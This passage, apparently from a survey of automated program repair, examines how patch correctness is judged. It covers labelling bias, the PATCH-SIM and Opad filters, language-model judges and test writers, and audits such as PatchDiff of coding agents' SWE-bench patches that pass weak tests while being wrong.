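Researchers who judge patches from their own tool have a reason to be generous, and nearly all the clear labelling errors favoured the tools. The outside developers overturned 10 "correct" labels and only 2 "incorrect" ones. The original authors admitted to Ye and colleagues that they had mislabelled patches from 6 of the 14 repair systems.

This pattern would also arise without favouritism. A reviewer who overlooks an input on which a patch misbehaves will tend to approve the patch, whoever wrote the tool. Ye and colleagues also looked for errors only among patches labelled "correct", so their ten cases could only be wrong patches that had been approved. And Martinez and colleagues labelled only 11 of the 84 patches from their own tools correct, which does not suggest that they were favouring those tools.

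Comparing authors' error rates when labeling patches from their own tools and from rival tools would help distinguish bias from oversight. Le and colleagues had labels of both kinds but do not report the comparison. They recommend that researchers publish their patches and labels so others can correct them. They also suggest running generated tests first to remove clearly wrong patches, leaving people to judge the rest. Both later checks depended on such publication. It doesn't prevent generous labels, but it makes them easier to find. The findings may not apply to the labels of researchers who keep their patches private.

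### Requirements that outsiders do not know

Independent reviewers have no tool to promote, but they know less about the project. The reviewers in the study by Le and colleagues were developers who had not written the programs or the fixes, and a project may have requirements that appear in neither. The researchers reply that the original developers would have been hard to recruit, since some of the fixes dated from 2006, and might have forgotten the details. They add that the patches were small, that the reviewers could consult the source code and the original developers' fix, and that only 44 of the 750 answers (5.9 per cent) were "I don't know".

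The reviewers gave few "I don't know" answers, which shows that they felt able to decide, but not that they were right. Martinez and colleagues spent far longer on each patch and still left 14 per cent undecided. The sample included nine patches that authors had labelled unknown, and a majority of the outside developers judged each one incorrect. The majority was probably wrong about at least one of them.

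That case is a patch for Chart-3, a bug in the charting library JFreeChart. The program stores the smallest and largest values in a series of data, and a copy of part of the series could keep the old values. The developers' fix clears the stored values when the program makes a copy. Three repair systems (Arja, DeepRepair and jGenProg) all produced the same patch, which instead recalculates the values whenever the program adds an item. Deciding whether this patch is equivalent to the developers' fix means working out whether the program could ever read an outdated value before the recalculation.

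The Arja team labelled a patch correct, the DeepRepair team labelled the same patch overfitting, and the jGenProg team labelled it unknown. Three to five outside developers reviewed it and judged it overfitting. DiffTGen had also found an input on which the patch behaved differently from the fix by the project's developers. Ye and colleagues then discussed the patch by email with the DeepRepair and jGenProg teams, and all of them eventually agreed that it was correct.

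Repair researchers, including people who had built one of the tools, made the final judgment, so it could also be wrong. But they had discussed the reasons at length, while the outside developers had voted separately after a few minutes each. Voting can correct individual mistakes, as the five changed answers suggest, but it doesn't help when all the voters lack the necessary knowledge. A project's maintainers are more likely to have that knowledge, and a later audit of coding agents asked maintainers to judge the patches.

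## Attempts to filter out wrong patches automatically

An expert can take hours to review a single patch carefully. The generated tests that Ye and colleagues used took less work, but their expected outputs came from the developers' fix. PatchDiff, the method in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), also relies on the developers' fix. Such methods can grade a repair tool on old bugs, but they cannot check a patch for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Several research groups have therefore built filters that need only the buggy program, its tests and the proposed patch.

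### How PATCH-SIM judges a patch

*Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2017) proposed a filter called PATCH-SIM. It is based on the idea that a bug affects only some of a program's behaviour. A good patch should change the execution of passing tests very little, because the program already handled those inputs properly, and the execution of failing tests a lot.

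Test results cannot show this difference, since every plausible patch passes every test. PATCH-SIM instead records the sequence of statements that each test runs, before and after the patch, and measures how far apart the two sequences are:

distance(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |LCS(*a*, *b*)| / max(|*a*|, |*b*|),

where LCS is the longest sequence that can be made from both *a* and *b* by deleting statements. If a test ran ten statements before the patch and runs eight of them, in the same order, afterwards, the distance is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2.

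PATCH-SIM rejects the patch if the largest distance for any passing test is at least 0.25, or if it is at least as large as the average distance for the failing tests. It uses the largest distance for passing tests because a wrong patch may affect only a few of them.

One of jKali's patches for the JFreeChart library shows why this can work. Drawing a chart with no data raised an exception, and the patch made the drawing method return immediately, so it never drew anything. The tests passed because they checked only that no exception occurred. But one of the passing tests had run through the whole drawing method before the patch and skipped it afterward, a large change in behavior for a test that the patch should hardly have affected.

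The project's own tests sometimes do not reach the behaviour that a patch breaks, so PATCH-SIM adds generated inputs. The correct outputs for these inputs are unknown, but the method only requires an estimate of whether the patch should change the program's behaviour on each one. This estimate relies on a second assumption, called TEST-SIM. A new input probably triggers the same bug if it runs through the buggy program much as a failing test does, and the program probably handles it correctly if it runs more like a passing test. Xiong and colleagues ran the test generator Randoop for three minutes per bug and kept up to 20 tests that reached the patched code. The average was only 7.1 per patch, and some patches had none.

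### What the original evaluation found

The researchers tried PATCH-SIM on 139 patches for Defects4J bugs, of which 110 were labelled wrong and 29 correct. It removed 62 of the wrong patches (56 per cent) and kept all 29 correct ones. Without the generated inputs, it still removed 54 wrong patches, so most of the benefit came from examining the existing tests more closely.

Eleven of the 29 "correct" labels used to evaluate PATCH-SIM came from the audit by Martinez and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues later showed that four of those 11 patches were wrong. PATCH-SIM had accepted all four. With the labels corrected, it removed 62 of 114 wrong patches and kept all 25 correct ones. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) also found duplicates among the 139 patches, so the sample is effectively smaller, but it still called the idea promising.

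Because Xiong and colleagues had so few correct patches, they also ran PATCH-SIM on 194 fixes written by the projects' developers, and it rejected 16 of them (8 per cent). Six of the rejected fixes had changed what the passing tests did. With the other ten, the program behaved almost as before but ran different statements, for instance by calling another method that does the same job. PATCH-SIM is therefore more likely to reject a patch that reorganises code, which correct patches from the early repair systems rarely did. Later systems write larger changes, so the result for developers' fixes is probably a better guide to how many of those systems' correct patches the filter would reject.

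### A re-test on patches that were nearly all wrong

Most repair tools stop at the first plausible patch, so collections like the one above contain only a few patches per bug. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, used PraPR, a tool that makes one-line changes to compiled Java code and is fast enough to try every patch in its search space. On 796 Defects4J bugs, it produced 1,988 plausible patches. Two people separately labelled each patch by comparing it with the developers' fix, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 83 of the patches (4 per cent) correct.

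PATCH-SIM could run on only 503 of these patches, 493 of them wrong. It removed 210 of the wrong patches (43 per cent) and three of the ten correct ones. Ten is too few for a reliable error rate, but PATCH-SIM also rejected many correct patches in two larger samples. In an earlier collection of patches from 21 other tools, it rejected 51 of 237 correct patches (22 per cent). It also rejected 65 of 175 developers' fixes (37 per cent), far more than the 8 per cent in the original evaluation.

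One of the three rejected patches changed `>=` to `>` in a condition that decides whether to raise an exception. Some passing tests that used to enter that branch then skipped it, so even a correct one-character change can break the assumption that passing tests should run much as before.

Yang, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 98.6 per cent for PATCH-SIM on the 503 patches, meaning that 210 of the 213 patches it rejected were wrong. Rejecting 213 patches at random would have scored almost as well, because 98.0 per cent of all the patches were wrong.

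The share of accepted patches that are correct depends on the filter's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of correct patches before filtering.

| | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches kept | Share correct before | Share correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 29 of 29 | 48 of 110 | 21% | 38% |
| The same error rates applied to PraPR's 1,988 patches | 83 of 83 | 831 of 1,905 | 4% | 9% |
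| Re-test on 503 patches | 7 of 10 | 283 of 493 | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The middle row is hypothetical. If PATCH-SIM had worked as well as it did in 2017, about 10 of every 11 patches it accepted would still have been wrong. Even a filter that never rejected a correct patch would have to remove 1,822 of the 1,905 wrong ones, or 96 per cent, for half of the patches it accepted to be correct.

The same arithmetic partly explains a much steeper fall for ODS, a classifier trained to predict correctness from 202 features of a patch's code. Of the patches ODS accepted, 84 per cent were correct in the earlier collection, but only 6 per cent were correct among PraPR's patches for the older Defects4J bugs. Correct patches made up 27 per cent of the first set and under 4 per cent of the second, so the figure would have dropped to about 34 per cent even if ODS's error rates had not changed. The rest of the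 fall came from higher error rates. ODS accepted 18 per cent of the wrong patches, up from 5 per cent, and rejected 32 of the 46 correct ones. It also rejected more than 40 per cent of developers' own fixes.

The base rate of 4 per cent is low partly because PraPR collects every plausible patch, and a few bugs supply a great many (one has 103). A tool that proposes one carefully ranked patch per bug would have a higher base rate, and the same filter would look better. Published results for a filter should therefore include the base rate.

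### Opad: looking only for crashes and memory errors

PATCH-SIM relies on a guess about what a correct patch would do. Opad instead relies on two rules that apply to almost any program: it should not crash or misuse memory. In *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017) built Opad for C programs and tried it on patches from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR.

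Opad runs a fuzzer on the inputs from the project's tests. The fuzzer changes inputs at random and keeps the changed inputs that reach new parts of the program. This gave between 452 and 31,904 new tests per bug. Opad runs them on the program before and after the patch, using Valgrind to detect memory errors. It rejects a patch only if the patched program does worse than the buggy one on at least one test. Large programs have other bugs, and this comparison avoids rejecting a patch for leaving an unrelated crash in place.

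Opad removed 321 of 427 wrong patches (75 per cent). But 248 of these were for a single libtiff bug, because the researchers had let SPR keep generating patches for it as long as Opad rejected them. For all the other bugs together, Opad removed 73 of 179 (41 per cent), about the same rate as for GenProg and AE's patches (49 of 120) and for Kali's (7 of 17).

Opad also rejected the correct patch for that same libtiff bug. The buggy program stopped before it reached an outdated internal check, while the patched program continued to the check and crashed there. Opad's rule had correctly detected a crash, but the outdated check caused it. The researchers reported the problem to libtiff's developers, who fixed it.

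Opad also reportedly helped SPR repair one more bug correctly, raising the total from 11 to 12. The bug was in Libtiff, which called a function meant for malformed images on some well-formed ones too. SPR's first patches disabled the call altogether. Opad generated tests with malformed images that exposed the error, and it rejected 13 such patches before SPR produced the correct one.

However, the total of 12 applies only when Opad checks for crashes alone. The version that removed 321 patches also runs memory checks, and it rejected SPR's correct patches for two PHP bugs. In the researchers' bug-by-bug results, that version leaves correct repairs for ten bugs, one fewer than SPR produced without a filter. Wu and colleagues also warn that extra tests can reduce the number of correct repairs a system finds within a fixed budget.

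Opad cannot detect a patch that removes a feature, since a program that does less is often less likely to crash. Its effectiveness also depends on the programming language. Java prevents most memory errors, and when Xiong and colleagues adapted Opad to Java, it removed none of their 110 wrong patches with the tests they had used for PATCH-SIM, and three with a larger set. In the later re-test, Yang, Wang and colleagues used far more generated tests, and Opad removed 14 to 18 per cent of PraPR's wrong patches, depending on the test generator. With EvoSuite, the better of the two generators for this purpose, it rejected only 2 of the 83 correct ones, but it rejected 14 per cent of developers' fixes, which tend to change more code.

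### Why tests copied from a buggy program cannot complete a fix

Both filters check a finished patch, whereas UnsatGuided, which Yu and colleagues built for Nopol, uses generated tests during the repair. It adds the tests one at a time to the constraint that Nopol's solver must satisfy, and discards any test that leaves Nopol unable to find a patch.

The generated tests copy their expected outputs from the buggy program, as in the February example, so the solver cannot learn from any of them what the program should do differently. At best, the method discards a test whose expected output is wrong.

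Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a small function that should add 1 to *x* when *x* is from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 otherwise. Its condition is `x < 5` where it should be `x < 8`, so it is wrong for 5, 6 and 7. Suppose the hand-written tests cover 0, 1, 6 and 8. A solver that looks for a single range might return `x < 7`, which is still wrong for 7.

- A generated test for 5 expects 4, the buggy answer. No single range can include 1 and 6 but leave out 5, so the solver fails and UnsatGuided discards the test.
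- A generated test for 7 expects 6, which is also the buggy answer. It agrees with `x < 7`, so UnsatGuided keeps it, and from then on the constraint rules out the correct condition.

The method can therefore recognise a bad test only where the human tests already determine the answer, which is where extra tests were of little use to the solver. For the 42 bugs for which Nopol found patches in the experiment, EvoSuite had generated a total of 260 tests that treated the bug as correct behaviour, and UnsatGuided discarded only 20 of them. It also discarded about 920 sound tests, because it drops any test that slows the solver down too much.

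Thirteen of Nopol's original patches were visibly incomplete. UnsatGuided improved two of them and made two worse. It did much better on regressions, as described earlier, and it turned one wrong patch into a correct one. But repairs that had taken Nopol a few minutes often took UnsatGuided an hour or more, and one averaged 24 hours.

### Language models as judges and as test writers

A language model might supply some of the missing knowledge about what a program is for. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested two early versions of this idea, neither of which runs the program. One used the model BERT to turn the buggy and patched code into lists of numbers, then trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier removed 74 per cent of PraPR's wrong patches but also rejected 23 of 76 correct ones (30 per cent). The share of correct patches among those left rose from 4 to 11 per cent.

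The other used the model CodeT5 to rank the patches for each bug by how predictable their code was, on the theory that correct code looks more natural. Among bugs with both correct and wrong patches, the first correct patch ranked about fourth out of nearly ten on average. The best of three older methods, which compare a patch with the code it replaces, ranked it about sixth. Ranking never rejects a correct patch, but it doesn't show when all the patches for a bug are wrong. Both models are small and old by current standards.

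Coding agents now write their own tests and use them to decide whether a patch is finished. Unlike EvoSuite, an agent can work out the expected output from the issue text, so its tests can in principle check for the intended change. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured how well this works on 619 tasks in ten programming languages. For each task, they collected patches from many agents, on average 45 that pass the benchmark's official tests and 89 that fail. They then had an agent write a test suite for the issue and ran it on every patch.

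The usual standard is that a test suite fails on the buggy program and passes on the reference patch. Lu and colleagues also ask whether it accepts other correct patches and rejects wrong ones.

| Agent's model | Fails on the bug, passes on the reference patch | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Tasks with no error of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
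| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |

The last column is the benchmark's main score. GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 57 of the 619 tasks, but its lead over the two Claude models is not statistically significant. The score is very strict, because one mistake among more than a hundred patches fails the whole task.

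The middle columns matter more to someone using the tests as a filter. Suppose an agent has produced 100 correct patches and 100 wrong ones. At these average rates, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would accept 50 of the correct patches and about 11 of the wrong ones, while Claude Opus 5's would accept 67 and about 14. Just over 80 per cent of the accepted patches would be correct in both cases, but Opus's tests would reject only 33 correct patches, compared with 50 for Sol's, even though Opus ranks lower on the main score. If correct patches were as rare as they were among PraPR's, only about one in six of the patches accepted by either model's tests would be correct.

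These rates look worse than they would in everyday use because Lu and colleagues left out issues that all their trial agents could easily reproduce. "Correct" here means passing the official tests, so a wrong patch that passes them counts as correct, and an agent's test that rejects it is penalized for a false rejection. The researchers tried to limit this problem by dropping tasks whose official tests looked weak or too closely tied to the reference patch. A language model did the first screening, and people reviewed the results.

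One of their examples comes from Caddy, a web server that would not start if its settings listed more than one default address. A test suite written by GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference patch, yet it accepted only 49 per cent of the correct patches and rejected 66 per cent of the wrong ones. Unlike the official tests, it did not check the order of the addresses, and it rejected patches that gave no error for an empty list. The issue mentions neither point. The suite may have been wrong on both, or the official tests may have been too strict about the order. Running more patches would not settle this, because somebody has to decide what Caddy's users need.

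## The PatchDiff audit of three coding agents

SWE-bench's public leaderboards rank coding agents by resolution rate. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 133 entries for SWE-bench Verified by September 2025, more than half of them from companies. The paper notes that software-engineering researchers who submit results usually also separate correct patches from overfitting ones, while papers aimed at the AI community report only how many patches passed.

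### Reading agents' patches by hand

In 2024 the developers of AutoCodeRover, an early coding agent, checked its results on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. Over three runs, the agent had produced a passing patch for 78 of them. At least two developers reviewed each patch, and another settled disagreements. They accepted a patch only if it had the same effect as the reference patch. *AutoCodeRover* (2024) reports a correct patch for 51 of the 78 tasks. For the other 27 (35 per cent), every passing patch was wrong.

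*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), an outside audit, examined the patches that SWE-agent, running on GPT-4, wrote for the full SWE-bench. The official results listed 286 tasks as resolved, but the logs showed every test passing for only 251. Three of the researchers independently compared those 251 patches with the reference patches. They also looked at the agent's logs and the record of its steps.

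| Verdict | Patches | Share of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.75% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.7% |
| Changes different files or functions from the reference patch | 9 | 3.6% |
| Issue text contained the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| Correct, but different from the reference patch | 76 | 30.3% |
| Correct, and more comprehensive than the reference patch | 15 | 6.0% |

Aleithan and colleagues say weak tests let through 78 patches (31 per cent), counting incorrect fixes, incomplete fixes and fixes made in different places from the developers'. The figure for incorrect fixes alone, 12.75 per cent, is easier to defend, because a patch can change a different file from the developers' and still be right. But one of their published examples of an incorrect fix looks mistaken. They fault a Django patch for reversing the keys of a Python dictionary where the developers reversed the dictionary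 itself, but reversing a Python dictionary already gives its keys in reverse order.

The 82 patches for issues that contained the solution are a separate problem, because the agent may have copied the fix rather than worked it out. A copied fix can still be correct. Later accounts tend not to distinguish this problem from weak tests. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a research roadmap, reports that SWE-agent's true solve rate fell from 12.47 to 3.97 per cent after manual audits, "revealing widespread weak or cosmetic solutions". The lower rate corresponds to the 91 patches in the last two rows of the table. Of the fall of 8.5 percentage points, the 78 patches blamed on weak tests account for 3.4, the 82 with leaked solutions for 3.6, and the 35 without a confirmed pass for 1.5.

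### Running the rest of the developers' tests

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu studied how common wrong patches were on the screened tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They chose three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, because each had public code or a published description. Together, the agents had 877 passing patches, with at most one per agent for each task.

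SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something that a project's other test files check without affecting its score. Wang, Pradel and Liu therefore began by running every existing test file twice for each task, once with the agent's patch and once with the reference patch. They looked for tests that passed with the reference patch and failed with the agent's.

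They reran each such test 20 times with the reference patch to discard tests that sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code. They also set aside patches that failed only tests of coding style, such as a check for trailing spaces. That left 68 patches (7.8 per cent of the 877), which they counted as incorrect.

One was CodeStory's patch for a Django task about session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor between requests. The task was to encode this data in an older format under a certain setting. The patch did so and passed the benchmark's tests, but it failed a test of the existing function for reading the older format, apparently because that function could not read the patch's output.

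Removing the 68 patches lowers CodeStory's resolution rate from 62.2 to 57.0 per cent, LearnByInteract's from 60.2 to 55.6 and OpenHands' from 53.0 to 49.2. The ranking stays the same. The judgement that these patches are wrong is fairly reliable, because the developers' own fix passes the same tests and most of the tests predate it. The failures were also easy to detect. The original pull request did not change these test files, so they were in the repository snapshot that each agent received, and an agent could have run them before submitting its patch.

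### How PatchDiff searches for a difference

The researchers built PatchDiff to find wrong patches that the developers' tests miss. It uses differential testing: a language model writes tests that pass with either the agent's patch or the reference patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff skips any patch that is identical to the reference patch apart from comments.

PatchDiff first selects which functions to test. A patch often changes a small internal function that nobody calls directly, and a difference there may have no effect users would notice. PatchDiff therefore runs the developers' tests on both patched versions and records the chain of calls from each test to a changed function. The first function in the chain outside the tests becomes a *target function*. Because the developers wrote tests that call it directly, they probably have definite expectations of what it should do.

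Suppose a calendar program's tests call `days_in_year`, which calls the February function. The target is `days_in_year` because the tests reach the changed code through it. If the agent's patch checks only for divisibility by 4 while the developers' patch uses the full leap-year rule, a test that expects 365 days in 2100 will fail on the agent's patch and pass on the developers'.

PatchDiff keeps up to ten target functions per patch, preferring those with the shortest call chains to the changed code. For each function, it gives GPT-4o mini (a small, cheap model) both patches, an example call chain for each patch, and the relevant code from before the fix. It prompts the model to compare the patches, reason about how they affect the target function, and write a test file that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The model writes ten versions of the test file.

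Many of these tests contain mistakes. If a test file doesn't distinguish the two patches and some of its tests fail with both, PatchDiff shows the model the results under the reference patch and asks it to repair the tests so that they pass with that patch. It allows two rounds of repair. It then discards any test that enters the program through a function other than a target function. Finally, it runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch and keeps the test only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

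PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches.

| Agent | Plausible patches | Fail other developer tests | Flagged by PatchDiff | Flagged, but pass all developer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 | 74 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 | 81 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 | 60 |
| Total | 877 | 68 | 260 | 215 |

Two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, distinguished none of the 133 patches they could be tried on from the developers' fixes, while PatchDiff distinguished 56. The comparison was hardly a fair one, because Pynguin kept crashing and produced tests for only three patches, and CoverUp had trouble setting up the environments that the projects need.

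The rate of 29.6 per cent (260 of 877) measures how often PatchDiff could find a difference, and a different model or a larger budget would change it. *Agentic Software Engineering* misreads it as the share of passing fixes that "introduced behavioral regressions or were incorrect", because Wu and colleagues count differences and errors separately.

Removing every flagged patch would lower the three agents' resolution rates by 17.3 points on average and shrink LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands from 7.2 points to 2.2. But removing them all treats every difference as an error.

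### The kinds of difference

Wang, Pradel and Liu sampled 77 flagged patches and worked out what caused each difference. They split each patch into separate changes of behaviour, such as handling a special case or raising an error under a new condition, and matched these with the changes in the reference patch.

| Cause of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behaviour, but in different ways | 36 |
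| The agent's patch makes an extra change | 21 |
| The two patches have no change in common | 16 |
| The agent's patch lacks a change that the developers made | 4 |

Thirteen of the 21 extra changes handle more situations than the developers' patches do, for instance by adding a safety check. The other eight change how the program does its main work. These agents were much more likely to add behaviour, whereas GenProg's patches had mostly removed it.

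An extra change may be harmless or even useful. The researchers later traced eight of the wrong patches in the sample to faulty extra changes, and they advise reviewers to treat such changes as a warning sign. If all eight are among the 21 patches with a decisive extra change, 38 per cent of those 21 were wrong, compared with 25 per cent of the rest (14 of 56). Because the sample is so small, this difference is weak evidence that patches with such changes are more likely to be wrong.

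A case from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, shows why the reference patch is an imperfect standard. When SymPy turned a tuple (a fixed list of values) with one element into Python code, it left out the comma that Python requires after that element. The developers' fix puts a comma before the closing bracket of every tuple, while LearnByInteract's patch adds one only if the tuple isn't empty. The agent's patch is better for empty tuples, because the developers' version would write `(,)`, which isn't valid Python.

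### Judging the 77 patches

The study's first author judged whether each of the 77 patches was correct, using the issue text, the results of the developers' tests and PatchDiff's tests, and the code of the agent's patch and the reference patch. A patch counted as correct if it met the requirements in the issue without introducing errors. Unlike AutoCodeRover's developers, the first author did not require it to match the reference patch. In ambiguous cases, the first author and a second author discussed the patch until they agreed on a verdict, which could be "uncertain".

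Nobody independently judged the patches a second time, so agreement between judges can't be measured as it was for the outside developers who judged Defects4J patches. The judges had no agent of their own in the comparison, but they did have a new tool whose value depended on finding wrong patches. Even so, they judged only 22 of the 77 patches incorrect.

| Verdict | Reason | Patches |
|---|---|---|
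| Incorrect | Resolves the issue but breaks other behaviour | 11 |
| | Resolves only part of the issue | 6 |
| | Resolves the issue but adds an unrelated harmful change | 3 |
| | Contains a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | The difference comes from a change by the developers that the issue did not need | 2 |
| | PatchDiff's test uses an input that the program need not handle | 2 |
| Uncertain | The available information does not settle what the program should do | 51 |

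#### A check that stopped checking

SymPy lets users create a point in the plane from two coordinates, but it rejects imaginary coordinates. Users can also switch off evaluation, so that expressions stay as written. In the task sympy-22714, a user switched evaluation off and tried to create the point (1, 2). SymPy wrongly raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted".

The check computed `im(a)`, the imaginary part of each coordinate, and raised the error if Python treated the result as true. For a real number the result is normally 0, which Python treats as false. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves `im(1)` as an unsimplified expression, which Python treats as true even though its value is 0, so the check wrongly raised the error. The developers changed the condition to `im(a).is_zero is False`, which raises the error only if SymPy can determine that the imaginary part is not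 zero.

CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The point (1, 2) now works, as does every other point with real coordinates, which resolves the issue as reported. PatchDiff's test tries to create a point with the imaginary unit as a coordinate and evaluation off. The developers' version rejects this invalid point, as the unpatched program did, but CodeStory's version creates it.

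According to SymPy's documentation, in a copy on DOKK, switching evaluation off for points is meant only to stop SymPy from converting decimal coordinates to fractions. That does not justify accepting imaginary coordinates, even if a user might expect the option to skip SymPy's checks too. The patch does on a small scale what GenProg's patches did to libtiff's overflow check.

#### A fix that works for some fractions

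One of the six partial fixes is LearnByInteract's patch for scikit-learn-14496, a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The task concerns OPTICS, a method for finding clusters in data. Its `min_samples` setting is the number of neighbours a point needs to count as the core of a cluster. According to the documentation, it can be a whole number above 1 or a fraction between 0 and 1, meaning a share of the data, rounded to at least 2 points. The bug was that fractions caused an error.

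LearnByInteract's patch corrected only some of the code involved, so certain fractions still cause an error, though of a different type. The documentation allows these values, so the patch is wrong under any reading of the issue. Tests could miss such a fault because passing at one fraction doesn't show that the others work. The OPTICS tests in a later release, in a copy hosted by Gemfury, include a check of a fractional `min_samples` at 0.1.

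The remaining errors are cruder. A LearnByInteract patch for Django fixes the bug but also repeats a neighbouring line, so the code adds every item to a list twice. A CodeStory patch for SymPy tries to catch a type of error that the file never defines. Python looks up that name only when an error occurs there, and none of the benchmark's tests caused one.

### From 77 patches to an estimate for all 877

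To estimate how many of the 877 patches were wrong, Wang, Pradel and Liu assumed that the 260 flagged patches contained the same share of wrong ones as the sample, 22 in 77. They then added the patches that had failed the developers' other tests without being flagged. Of the 68 failures, PatchDiff had flagged 45, so there were 23 of these:

(22/77 × 260 + 23) / 877 = (74.3 + 23) / 877 ≈ 11 per cent.

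About 97 wrong patches in 1,500 attempts (three agents with 500 tasks each) would inflate the average resolution rate by 6.5 percentage points. The paper reports 6.2 points in its abstract (repeated in the conference programme) and 6.4 in its introduction and results. These differences are negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

The largest of these is what to do with the uncertain patches. The estimate of 11 per cent in effect counts all 51 as correct. Counting them all as wrong raises the share of wrong patches in the sample from 22 to 73 in 77:

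(73/77 × 260 + 23) / 877 = (246.5 + 23) / 877 ≈ 31 per cent.

| What counts as wrong | Wrong patches | Share of 877 | Inflation of the resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only patches that the researchers found to be wrong, with no extrapolation | 79 | 9% | 5.3 points |
| Extrapolated, with uncertain patches counted as correct | 97 | 11% | 6.5 points |
| Extrapolated, with uncertain patches counted as wrong | 270 | 31% | 18 points |

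The 79 patches in the top row are the 68 that failed the developers' tests and 11 others found by manual reading. The other 11 of the 22 incorrect patches in the sample had already failed those tests. A slightly better extrapolation starts from the 66 sampled patches that had passed all the developers' tests, of which 11, or one in six, were wrong. Applying that rate to all 215 such patches gives 36, and adding the 68 that failed gives 104 wrong patches, or 12 per cent. By this estimate, running the tests that the projects already had exposes about two-thirds of the wrong patches.

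The estimate is also subject to sampling error. If the sample was random, the true share of clearly incorrect patches among the 260 is probably between 20 and 37 per cent, which puts the overall estimate between about 9 and 14 per cent. The real margin is likely to be wider, because all three agents often attempted the same task, and a gap in that task's tests can allow a wrong patch from each agent to pass. Wu and colleagues prefer to report the raw counts, since the extrapolation is valid only if the study's sampling assumptions are correct.

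The true figure could be higher than 31 per cent. Nobody read the 594 patches that passed all the developers' tests and that PatchDiff did not flag, and every figure in the table counts them as correct. PatchDiff missed 23 of the 68 patches that failed the developers' tests, so it does overlook some wrong patches. It also cannot generate a test for a changed function that none of the developers' tests reaches, and errors are most likely to go unnoticed in untested code.

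These estimates are far below the 35 per cent that AutoCodeRover's developers found in their own patches, unless one counts most of the uncertain cases as wrong. The agents, the tasks and the standard for correctness all differed. AutoCodeRover's developers counted a patch as wrong if it did what the issue asked but differed from the reference patch in some other respect, whereas Wang, Pradel and Liu would have called it correct or uncertain. The rates also may not apply to current agents. By September 2025, the best entry that Martinez and Franch found on the Verified leaderboard resolved 76.8 per cent of tasks, well above the rate for any of the three agents here.

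Wang, Pradel and Liu suggest adding the tests that expose wrong patches to the benchmark, so that nobody has to find the same mistake by hand again. *UTBoost* (2025) and *SWE-ABS* (2026) have since tried to strengthen SWE-bench's tests systematically.

### What the issue leaves open

One of the 51 uncertain patches concerns matplotlib, a plotting library. A user could not save a figure with Python's standard method for storing objects, because the figure held a reference to its canvas (the part that draws it on the screen) and Python cannot store a canvas. CodeStory's patch drops the reference when the figure is saved and leaves it empty after loading, a common way to handle such errors. The developers made the program look up the canvas whenever it needs it, so the canvas is available after loading.

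The user can save the figure with either patch. The issue doesn't specify whether the canvas should be available afterwards, and Wang, Pradel and Liu found nothing in the repository that settled the question. A matplotlib maintainer might have been able to answer it immediately.

At the rate in the sample, about 170 of the 877 patches, or a fifth, would differ from the reference patch in a way that outsiders cannot judge. OpenAI's screening for vague issues could hardly have removed this problem. An issue can be clear about what is broken and still leave open dozens of details of how the repaired program should behave, most of which matter only when two patches handle them differently. PatchDiff searches for those details, so the 51 verdicts don't imply that two-thirds of the issues in SWE-bench Verified are badly written.

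Other studies of agents' patches have found the same gap. *AutoCodeRover* describes issues in which the agent fixed only the faulty case the user reported, while the developers also fixed similar cases the user had not mentioned. In other issues, the user had proposed a preliminary patch that differed from the developers' fix and misled the model. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) tried to catch wrong patches for SWE-bench Verified with checks derived from the issue. Just over a quarter of the wrong patches that its checks missed did fix the reported problem, but the developers had gone further than the issue asked.

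Based on the uncertain cases, Wang, Pradel and Liu recommend that agents notice when a requirement is missing and ask the user about it, and that benchmarks use better-specified issues. SWE-Bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommended, adds written requirements and interface descriptions to its tasks. But Wu and colleagues point out that this changes the task, because an agent that can resolve an issue from a curated specification may not be able to resolve it from the user's original report.

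## Strengthened tests for SWE-bench, and tests that reject correct patches

*UTBoost* and *SWE-ABS* use language models to write extra tests for SWE-bench. Later submissions would have to pass these tests as well as the original ones. But a new test can reject correct patches, as some of SWE-bench's original tests already do.

### How UTBoost adds tests

UTBoost first uses GPT-4o to choose where to add new tests. The model uses the issue text, the developers' tests and an outline of the repository to pick three files, then functions or classes within them, then specific lines. It then writes tests to add there, given those lines and ten more on either side. UTBoost samples 61 versions per task, most at settings that make the output more varied.

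Like PatchDiff, UTBoost runs the new tests on the reference patch and on each agent's passing patch, and flags the task if the results differ. Two of the researchers then read the tests and patches and agreed on whether the original tests were inadequate.

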